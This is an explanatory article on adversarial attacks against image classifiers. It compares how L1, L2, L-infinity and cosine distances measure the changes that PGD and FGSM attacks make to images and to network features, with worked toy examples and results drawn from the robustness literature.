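# How far adversarial attacks move images and their features, measured by L1, L2, L-infinity and cosine distance

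## What does it mean to say that an adversarial image is close to the original?

An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a picture of a washing machine and altered copies of it, then pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the prints. The app labelled the clean print correctly but mislabelled the altered ones.

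An adversarial image must differ only slightly from the original. Replacing the original with a photograph of a cat can make a classifier answer "cat", but nobody would call that an attack. A definition of an adversarial example therefore has to specify a distance measure. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical definition. An image $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$ gives a new image $x' = x + \delta$, which is adversarial if the model's answer for $x'$ differs from its answer for $x$ and $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$ in some norm. A norm is a rule that assigns a length to a vector, and the maximum length $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

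### Pixels and features

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of $h \times w$ pixels as a vector of $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of $3hw$ values. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Some papers use the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, so a limit of 8 on the size of a change in one paper is the same as a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, in another.

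The classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's output is a vector of activations, which are the image's features at that layer. (Stevinson and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a single concept that the network encodes as a direction in this vector.) The features $h$ that enter the final classification layer are called the pre-logits. The final layer has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score for that class, the logit $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. The class with the largest logit is the model's prediction, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

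An attack therefore moves the pixels by $\delta$ and the features at every layer by $\Delta h = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$. The attacker's budget limits the size of $\delta$ but not that of $\Delta h$.

### Four ways to measure a change

For an original vector $x$ and a changed vector $x' = x + \delta$, with $i$ running over the entries:

- L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
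- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L∞ distance is the largest single difference, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $1 - \dfrac{x \cdot x'}{\lVert x \rVert_2 \, \lVert x' \rVert_2}$.

Carlini and Wagner also use L0, the number of pixels that differ at all.

A toy image with four values, $x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)$, shows how much these measures can disagree. Change A adds $+0.1, -0.1, +0.1, -0.1$ to the four values. Change B adds 0.2 to the last value only. The table also includes a third change, which brightens the whole image by multiplying each value by 1.25.

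| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every value moves by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| B: one value moves by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Brightening by a quarter | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0 |

Whether A or B is larger depends on the norm. A is twice as large as B in L1, half as large in L∞, and the same size in L2. All three comparisons are correct because the norms measure different things. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L∞ takes only the largest change, and L2 lies between them because squaring gives large differences extra weight.

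Cosine distance is larger for A than for B, as L1 is, but for an unrelated reason. The three norms depend on $\delta$ alone, whereas cosine distance also depends on the direction of $\delta$ relative to $x$. B raises the last value of $x$, which is already the brightest, so it mostly lengthens the vector, and cosine distance ignores length. Adding the same 0.2 to the darkest value instead would leave all three norms unchanged but raise the cosine distance from 0.006 to 0.015. In the extreme case, brightening the whole image by a constant factor gives larger L1 and L2 distances than either A or B, but a cosine distance of zero.

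Cosine distance also scales differently. For small angles, $1 - \cos\theta$ is close to $\theta^2/2$, so halving a small perturbation halves its L1, L2 and L∞ size but cuts its cosine distance to about a quarter. Halving change A, for example, reduces its cosine distance from 0.017 to 0.004. The same change may therefore have a cosine distance that looks tiny beside its L2 distance.

### How projected gradient descent works

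There are two ways to set up the search for an adversarial example. An attacker can insist on a wrong answer and look for the smallest perturbation that produces one, which is what Carlini and Wagner's attacks do. Or the attacker can fix the budget in advance and look for the most damaging perturbation inside it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the fixed-budget route. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

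$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each value rises.
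3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the step has left the budget, move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
5. Clip every value to the valid range, 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the norm. "Fastest" means the largest rise in loss per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure distance. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) gives the rule for each norm. The last column of the table applies these rules to the toy image, assuming that the gradient there is $g = (1, -2, 2, -4)$ and choosing step sizes so that each step has an L2 length of 0.2.

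| Norm | Steepest step | Projection onto the budget | Step for $g = (1, -2, 2, -4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$: every value moves by the same amount | clip each entry of $\delta$ to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ | $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ |
| L2 | $\alpha \cdot g / \lVert g \rVert_2$: values move in proportion to the gradient | if $\delta$ is too long, rescale it to length $\epsilon$ | $(0.04, -0.08, 0.08, -0.16)$ |
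| L1 | $\alpha$ on the one value with the largest gradient, in the direction of its sign | shrink all entries of $\delta$ towards zero by a common amount | $(0, 0, 0, -0.2)$ |

The L∞ step is change A, and the L1 step is change B turned downwards. To first order, the loss rises by $g \cdot \delta$, which is 0.9 for the L∞ step, 1.0 for the L2 step and 0.8 for the L1 step. The L2 step must raise the loss most here because all three steps have the same L2 length. If they had the same L∞ size instead, the L∞ step would raise it most. Which norm appears to make the strongest attack therefore depends on how the budgets are matched.

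#### The awkward case of L1

Attacks in practice don't use the pure L1 step, because it changes only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values at a time. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) instead change a few values at once. They select the values whose gradients are largest in magnitude, move each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, and scale the step to a fixed L1 length. Maini and colleagues do much the same, but draw the number of values at random between 5 and 20.

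*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) partly justifies this apparent shortcut. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so changing a single value cannot use up an L1 budget of 12. For an L1 budget of $\epsilon$, the steepest step within this range changes more than $2\epsilon$ values on average when pixel values are drawn at random, or more than 24 values at a budget of 12. L1 attacks tend to leave most of an image unchanged, but *Sparse-PGD* (2024) points out that this is not guaranteed.

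The L1 projection uses soft-thresholding rather than clipping or rescaling. Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry, sets to zero any entry that would change sign, and picks the amount so that the sizes add up to exactly $\epsilon$. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, by Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, gave fast algorithms for it. Suppose that the L1 budget is 0.4 and that a step leaves the toy image with the perturbation $(0, 0, 0.3, 0.5)$, which totals 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from both nonzero entries gives $(0, 0, 0.1, 0.3)$, which totals 0.4.

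Clipping to the valid range then changes the perturbation to $(0, 0, 0.1, 0.2)$, because the last value of the image was 0.8 and can rise by only 0.2. This uses only 0.3 of the 0.4 budget. Croce and Hein showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD left part of the budget unused for the same reason, and they derived the exact projection onto the set of points that satisfy both the L1 budget and the valid range. In the toy case it gives $(0, 0, 0.2, 0.2)$, which uses the full 0.4. The exact projection made almost every L1 attack they tried stronger. The problem does not arise for L∞, where both limits apply to each value separately. An L1 budget is only an upper limit on displacement, and an attack may move the image much less.

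#### Budgets and step sizes

On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard budget in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and they use 12 in L1. These numbers are on different scales, so the L1 budget of 12 can't be called larger than the L2 budget of 0.5. Change A, for example, has an L1 distance of 0.4 and an L2 distance of 0.2, and both describe the same change.

Attackers usually choose steps that add up to more than the budget. For L∞ training attacks on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues take 40 steps of 0.003, a total of 0.12, with a budget of 0.03. The image can reach the edge of the allowed region early and spend the remaining steps moving along it, because projection returns the image to the region whenever a step takes it outside. This is one reason to expect PGD images to lie at or near the limit in the attack's norm, whatever their distance from the original in other norms.

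#### Two simpler relatives, and the random start

PGD grew out of two earlier L∞ attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every value by the whole budget, $x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images. Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the step with a small $\alpha$ and clipped the result after each step. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start, so it begins at the original image. On the 0-to-255 scale, they moved each value by 1 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8.

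Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For any one image, the final losses clustered tightly, but the end points were about as far apart as one would expect two random points within the budget to be, and the angles between them were close to 90°. An image therefore has a great many adversarial counterparts, all equally near to it under the attacker's norm.

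#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer defends a model by running PGD against the current model during training and updating the weights $\theta$ on the attacked images. Formally, this is a min-max problem in which the attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the loss and the developer picks $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images.

A model can resist changes that are small under one norm and still be vulnerable to changes that are small under another. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, note that the robustness gained by training against one norm does not carry over to the others. On CIFAR-10, a model that Maini and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks classified about half of the test images correctly under L∞ attack and 16% under L1 attack. The two attack budgets are not equal in any common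 measure, so the size of this gap partly reflects how generous the L1 budget of 12 is.

### Three things people call closeness

"Close" can mean that the perturbation is small in a chosen norm, that a person sees no difference between the adversarial image and the original, or that the two images have similar features inside the model. The attacker enforces the first condition, but the other two have to be tested.

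#### Small in a norm, unchanged to the eye

Norm budgets began as a stand-in for human judgement. Mądry and colleagues say that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, settle on L∞, and leave fuller notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner are blunter: "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity." They decline to say which norm is best and use three of them because earlier work did. (Researchers have since fitted distances to human judgements directly, LPIPS among them.)

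Distance is a good stand-in for visual similarity when the changes are small. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people can't see. Kurakin and colleagues used L∞ limits of at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale in their camera experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

For larger changes, the norms are no longer a reliable guide to whether two images look alike. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, leaving nothing to recognise. Tramèr and Boneh study attacks that rotate an image slightly or shift it by up to three pixels. A person still sees the same object, but in a detailed image the shift moves every edge to different entries of the vector, so the L1, L2 and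 L-infinity norms of the change can all be large.

So keeping the norm of a change below some limit is, at best, sufficient to keep people from noticing it. It doesn't follow that the norm measures how noticeable a change is.

#### Small in a norm, near in the features

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a tiny change in pixels can become a large change inside the network. Suppose a single unit computes $w \cdot x$, with one weight for each of the image's $n$ values and an average weight magnitude of $m$. An L∞ perturbation that moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the shift therefore grows with the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\epsilon = 8/255$, it is about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

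An adversarial perturbation causes misclassification through its direction, which a norm does not measure, so two perturbations of the same pixel size can produce quite different features. Random noise of the same L∞ size has an expected dot product of zero with $w$, because its contributions cancel. Consistent with this, Kurakin and colleagues observe that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

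#### Unchanged to the eye, near in the features

When adversarial examples were discovered, computer-vision researchers were already using the distance between a network's features as a rough measure of how similar two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues called this measure "clearly flawed", because images that no person can tell apart may be put in different classes. The objection is sound, but a change of class doesn't show how far the features had to move.

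For the pre-logits, a little algebra supplies a minimum. Suppose that the model answers $j$ for the original image and $k$ for the attacked one. The logit of $k$ has to overtake the logit of $j$, which requires $(w_k - w_j) \cdot \Delta h$ to exceed the original gap $z_j - z_k$. It follows that

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert_2 > \frac{z_j - z_k}{\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert_2}.$$

An attack must therefore move the pre-logits at least some distance to change the model's answer. For an image that the model classified by a narrow margin, this minimum may be tiny compared with the usual distance between unrelated images, and an attack that stopped there would leave the image close to its original in features as well as in pixels. But PGD runs for a fixed number of steps and keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so it can move the pre-logits well past the point where that happened.

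## How far does each kind of PGD attack move the image?

A budget fixes the size of a perturbation in one norm, and arithmetic then restricts its size in the others. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $d$ entries,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

Together these bounds give $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) prove the two inequalities that link L1 and L2 in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*. The square of the L1 norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus cross terms that are never negative, so L1 can't be smaller than L2. The upper bound on L1 follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the entries' magnitudes and a vector of ones.

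The lower limits hold exactly when a single entry is nonzero, and the upper limits when all entries have the same magnitude. Real perturbations fall in between, depending on how evenly the attack spreads the change. If $k$ values each change by $m$ and the rest don't change, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances are $km$, $\sqrt{k}\,m$ and $m$. The ratio of L2 to L∞ is then $\sqrt{k}$, so squaring it gives a rough count of the values that changed substantially. A perturbation with a ratio of 10 has the same L2 and L∞ sizes as a change of equal magnitude to 100 values.

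For CIFAR-10, $d = 3072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. The table shows how far an attack can move the image under each of the three standard budgets if it uses the full budget.

| Budget | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | at most 96.4 | at most 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 to 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 to 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 12 | 0.22 to 3.46 | 0.004 to 1 |

(The L2 ceiling in the last row is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ and not 12, because no value can move by more than 1.)

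These budgets are standard, but each allows changes that the other doesn't. An L∞ attack that changes every value by the maximum moves the image 3.5 times as far in L2 distance as the L2 budget allows. An L2 attack can change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ limit.

The mismatch grows with image size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 distance of up to 12.2 and an L1 distance of up to 4,722. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one value, but spread evenly it comes to 0.0013 per value, a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. If an L∞ budget and an L2 budget allow the same maximum L2 distance on CIFAR-10, the L∞ budget allows seven times as much as the L2 budget on ImageNet.

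Papers often compare L∞ and L2 attacks without converting their budgets to the same measure. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 64/255, and calls the L2 attack weaker "at comparable nominal budgets". On a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ budget allows an L2 distance 48 times the L2 budget. That difference is enough to explain the result, though the paper attributes it to the L2 limit spreading the change over all pixels while the L∞ limit lets each pixel reach its maximum. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses budgets of 5 in L2 and 3/255 in L∞. These would nearly match on a 224 × 224 image, where 3/255 allows an L2 distance of 4.6.

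### Where L∞ and L2 attacks land

The inequalities allow wide ranges, so we need measurements to see where PGD falls within them. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with two versions of PGD, one with an L∞ budget of 0.03 and one with an L2 budget of 0.25. They attacked three copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier: one with regular training, one adversarially trained against L2 attacks, and one against L∞ attacks. For each perturbation that changed the model's answer to a wrong one, they computed the ratio of L2 to L∞, and they reported the smallest and largest ratios.

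| Model | L2/L∞ ratio, L2 attack | Images misclassified | L2/L∞ ratio, L∞ attack | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.6 to 14.4 | 86% | 43.6 to 55.4 | 96% |
| L2-trained | 3.3 to 14.3 | 8% | 45.8 to 55.4 | 52% |
| L∞-trained | 1.6 to 7.3 | 10% | 45.4 to 55.4 | 44% |

On the regular model, the L∞ attack's perturbations have a largest entry of 0.03, so their L2 lengths run from $43.6 \times 0.03 = 1.31$ to $55.4 \times 0.03 = 1.66$, which is five to seven times the L2 attack's entire budget. Because $\delta_i^2$ is never more than $|\delta_i|$ times the largest entry, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 / \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$. This puts the L∞ attack's L1 distance between 57 and 92, while the L2 attack's L1 distance can't exceed 13.9.

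Either the L2 or the L∞ attack can move the image further in L∞ distance. If the L2 perturbations used their full budget of 0.25, their largest single changes ranged from 0.017 to 0.054, so some would also have met the L∞ limit of 0.03. Those perturbations were smaller than the L∞ attack's in L1 and L2, and no larger in L∞.

Despite the extra distance, the L∞ attack raised the misclassification rate only from 86% to 96%. Garaev and colleagues also ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the model's answer changes, and found a mean L2 distance of 0.17 for the regular ResNet-50. PGD under the L∞ budget moved images eight to ten times as far, so most of that distance was unnecessary for changing the answer.

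Repeating the ratio experiment on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, gave almost the same ranges for the regular model: 4.5 to 14.8 for the L2 attack and 39.7 to 55.4 for the L∞ attack. Both experiments report only the minimum and maximum ratios, which is a weakness because one odd image can set either of them, and the typical ratio could lie anywhere in between.

#### Why the L∞ attack goes to the corners

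An L∞ budget allows a box of perturbations, in which each value can change by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others. The first-order gain in loss, $g \cdot \delta$, is therefore largest at a corner of the box, where every entry is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, matching the sign of its gradient. At a corner the ratio is exactly $\sqrt{d}$, or 55.4, which is the maximum in every L∞ column of the table.

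The minimum of 43.6 probably has a different cause, which is clipping to the valid pixel range. A white pixel can't get any brighter and a black one can't get any darker, so a photograph with a large white or black background would lose much of its perturbation. With FGSM at 0.03, Garaev and colleagues found ratios as low as 41.9 on the regular model. FGSM's single step puts every value with a nonzero gradient at its limit, so only zero gradients or clipping can push its ratio below 55.4, and clipping is the likelier cause. PGD's minimum is slightly higher than FGSM's, so there is no sign that its repeated steps left many more values short of their limits.

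#### Why the L2 attack concentrates

An L2 budget limits the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. The best first-order perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so it is just as uneven across pixel values.

If a perturbation's 3,072 entries were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest would typically be about 3.7 times the root-mean-square entry, and the ratio of L2 to L∞ would be about 15. The measured ratios on the regular model run from 4.6 to 14.4, so the most even L2 perturbations were about as even as random noise of this kind. The least even were much more concentrated, with the same L2 and L∞ sizes as an equal change to about 21 values, although most of the other values probably moved a little too.

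Garaev and colleagues' ratios indicate that L∞ attacks spread their perturbations more evenly across pixels than L2 attacks. This conflicts with the suggestion in their discussion that L2 attacks distribute perturbations more smoothly, at least if "smoothly" means evenly across pixels.

#### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training barely changes the L∞ columns. Each step of an L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so the attack pushes the image toward the corners of the L∞ ball on any model.

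For the L2 attack on the L∞-trained model, the ratios were 1.6 to 7.3, which at the full budget of 0.25 means that the largest single change was between 0.034 and 0.156. On these figures, every successful L2 perturbation changed at least one value by more than 0.03, the limit used in the model's training. If the model resists changes within that limit well, the successful L2 attacks should mostly be those that put a larger change on a few values. The evidence is thin, because only 10% of the attacks succeeded and the ratios describe only those. But the range on CINIC-10 was nearly the same, 1.2 to 7.3, with 15% success.

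By contrast, the L2-trained model's range of 3.3 to 14.3 is close to the regular model's, even though the attack succeeded on only 8% of images.

### PGD can stop well short of its limit

A badly tuned PGD attack may use only a small part of its budget. Asghar and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on 1,000 photographs from a subset of ImageNet. They added up the increases and the decreases in pixel values separately and reported the larger sum, a one-sided form of L1 distance. PGD moved the images 65% as far as FGSM did at the smallest $\epsilon$, 0.005, and 24% as far at the largest, 0.3. A PGD attack that reached the corners of the $\epsilon$-box would have moved the images about as far as FGSM did.

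Step size is a plausible cause. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a test of PGD on tables of cybersecurity data, with ten steps at each of five step sizes between 0.005 and 0.10. PGD became stronger with each increase in step size, but it was stronger than FGSM only at 0.05 and above. If ten steps add up to exactly the budget, a value that starts at its original position must have the same gradient sign at every step to reach its limit. A single reversal leaves it 20% short.

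L2 budgets can go unused as well. Garaev and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Inception V3 on 224 × 224 images with five steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 100. Using the whole budget would change the pixel values by a root mean square of 0.26, or 66 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Yet accuracy fell only from 94% to 91.2%, so the attack probably didn't move the images that far.

*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark on tabular data, reports the opposite order, with PGD frequently producing the largest L2 distances among attacks with an L∞ limit. With equal limits, PGD's L2 distance can exceed FGSM's only if clipping or zero gradients reduced FGSM's, so the order probably reflects the settings of the two attacks more than any general property of PGD.

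### L1 attacks move a few values a long way

Under an L1 budget, moving one value by 0.5 uses as much of the budget as moving fifty values by 0.01. If one value has twice the gradient of another, changing it affects the loss twice as much per unit. The attacker therefore does best to change the value with the largest gradient until it can move no further, then go on to the next, which makes the perturbation sparse.

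Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the attack can change each one before moving on to the next. The steepest step that Croce and Hein derived for this range moves one value at a time all the way to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread uniformly over the range, a budget of 12 is enough to change 24.7 values on average, or 0.8% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

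The mean square of a uniform push is 1/3, so such a step, with 24 pushes, moves the image an L2 distance of about $\sqrt{24/3} \approx 2.8$. Its L∞ distance is close to 1. The L2 distance is larger than the L∞ attack can reach at 8/255 (1.74), but the L1 distance is an eighth of what that attack can reach. At the standard budgets, therefore, whether the L1 or the L∞ attack changes the image more depends on the norm used to compare them.

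An actual attack takes many steps, and its final perturbation may be less sparse than the ideal single step. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, ℓ1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all values. Each later step changes two thirds as many values as the best perturbation so far. Towards the end, each step changes roughly 24 values, twice the budget of 12, although the number varies between models. Since 24 is two thirds of 36, this implies that the final perturbation changes around 36 values. Spreading a total of 12 over 36 values gives an L2 distance of at least 2, which is still above the L∞ attack's maximum.

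#### The smallest perturbations

Attacks that search for the smallest adversarial perturbation give a separate check on this concentration. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) searched separately for the smallest L1 distance and the smallest L2 distance. On CIFAR-10 the median distances were 3.69 in L1 and 0.38 in L2, averaged over one regular and two adversarially trained models. On ImageNet they were 12.10 and 0.35.

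These numbers can be combined even though they come from different perturbations. The perturbation from the L1 search is adversarial, so its L2 length can't be below the smallest adversarial L2 length. Its ratio of L1 to L2 is therefore at most about $3.69/0.38 = 9.7$. Changing $k$ values equally gives a ratio of $\sqrt{k}$, so the perturbation is at least as concentrated as an equal change to 94 values, or 3% of the image. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 1,200 values, or 0.8%. These estimates are rough because they use medians and averages over models, but the order of magnitude should hold.

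The smallest L2 perturbation is no larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by 0.23 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale on ImageNet, compared with 1.7 steps on CIFAR-10.

#### How sparse is sparse?

How far a PGD attack moves the image depends on the measure and the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares ℓ1-APGD with an attack called AFW, which limits the norm $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ at $p = 1.01$, almost the same as L1. The ℓ1-APGD perturbations were sparser on the paper's first measure of sparsity, but for most models they were less sparse on a strict count of changed values (L0). So two attacks with nearly the same budget can spread their changes quite differently. To guarantee sparsity, researchers limit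 L0 itself, as *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) does.

The same comparison found that adversarial training generally makes both attacks less sparse, as measured by L0. In the L2 attacks on the L∞-trained ResNet-50, the successful perturbations became more concentrated, as measured by the ratio of L2 to L∞. Both could be true of a single perturbation, because L0 counts every change equally, whatever its size, while the ratio depends heavily on the largest change.

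There is better evidence that L∞ training leaves a model vulnerable to concentrated changes. Croce and Hein tested two published CIFAR-10 models from the same software library with a set of strong L1 attacks. At an L1 budget of 12, the L2-trained model kept 26.9% accuracy and the L∞-trained model kept 4.9%. At a budget of 8, they kept 44.2% and 16.0%.

### Cosine distance between pixels is tiny, and depends on the zero point

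Suppose that $\delta$ is at right angles to the image $x$, and write $r = \lVert\delta\rVert_2 / \lVert x \rVert_2$. Then $x \cdot (x + \delta) = \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, and the attacked image has length $\lVert x \rVert_2 \sqrt{1 + r^2}$, so

$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

Assuming a right angle between $\delta$ and $x$ is reasonable, because an attack chooses the sign of each change from the gradient, which has little to do with how bright the pixel is, and two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the cosine between $\delta$ and $x$ were 0.3, the cosine distance would fall by only about a tenth. No other direction would increase it much either, because the largest cosine distance for a given $r$ is $1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is also close to $r^2/2$ when $r$ is small.

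CIFAR-10 pixel values average about 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their root-mean-square value is about 0.54 and a typical image has an L2 length of about 30. The third column of the table follows from these figures.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Cosine distance after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, budget 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00014 | 0.0006 |
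| L∞, 8/255, at a corner | 1.74 | 0.0017 | 0.008 |
| L1, budget 12, steepest step | 2.8 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The L∞ perturbations that Garaev and colleagues measured on the regular model have L2 lengths of 1.31 to 1.66, which correspond to cosine distances of 0.0010 to 0.0015. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports a measured L2 difference of 3% between the original and attacked images for an FGSM step of 0.015. With $r = 0.03$, the cosine distance is similarly small, at about 0.00045.

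For small attacks on a given image, pixel cosine distance is roughly proportional to the squared L2 distance. These numbers look small mainly because of that squaring.

The cosine distance also depends on how the images are preprocessed. Many image pipelines subtract the data set's average pixel value before passing an image to the network. Doing this to both images leaves $\delta$ unchanged, and with it the L1, L2 and L∞ distances. But the length of $x$ falls from 30 to about 14, because most of it came from overall brightness. The cosine distance therefore rises more than fourfold, as the last column of the table shows.

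Asghar and colleagues reduced the brightness of their photographs to three quarters of the original, which moved them further in L1 than PGD did at its largest $\epsilon$. But the cosine distance between the raw pixel vectors is zero, apart from rounding, as it was for the brightened toy image. Subtracting the data set's mean from both images first makes the distance nonzero.

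## How far do the features move, layer by layer?

An L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of at most 1.74. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are about 19.6 apart, because pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and $\sqrt{2} \times 0.25 \times 55.4 \approx 19.6$. The attack therefore moves the image by at most 9% of the typical distance between unrelated images. Yet the network gives the attacked image a different label, as it does most unrelated images, so a displacement that is small at the input becomes large somewhere in the network.

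### Putting the layers on one scale

Raw distances are no use for comparing layers to find where the growth happens, partly because layers differ in dimension. ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier with 18 layers, produces 65,536 activations per CIFAR-10 image in its early layers and only ten logits at the end. If every activation changed by 0.01, the L2 displacement would be 2.56 in the early layers and 0.03 at the logits.

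The other problem is that the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. If we multiply one ReLU layer's activations by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network computes the same function and the same attacks succeed, but the raw displacement at the scaled layer is ten times as large. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a similar problem in practice, where adding a denoising block to a network and training the whole network tends to change the size and distribution of all its features. This makes it hard to compare feature noise between models.

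Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, deal with both problems by dividing each displacement by the average distance between unrelated images at the same layer. If $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the features of the original and attacked images at layer $i$, and $d$ is the chosen distance, the normalised displacement is

$$\frac{d(h_i, h_i')}{N_i}, \qquad N_i = \text{the average of } d \text{ over pairs of different images}.$$

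A value of 0 means the features have not moved, and a value of 1 means they have moved as far as the average distance between the features of two images. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten doesn't change the value, because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by ten.

Other papers scale the displacement differently, so we can't compare their numbers directly. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) divides the L1 displacement by the L1 length of the original image's features. This also cancels the arbitrary scale, but the result depends on the zero point. If all images share a large component at some layer, a displacement may look small beside the length of the features even when it is as large as the distance between two images' features. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues,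 2025) divides the squared L2 displacement by the number of activations, which corrects for dimension but not for scale.

#### Noise as a control

Normalised displacement can grow with depth for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, a network might amplify every small change to its input. To test for this, we also have to measure how far the features move when we add random noise of the same size.

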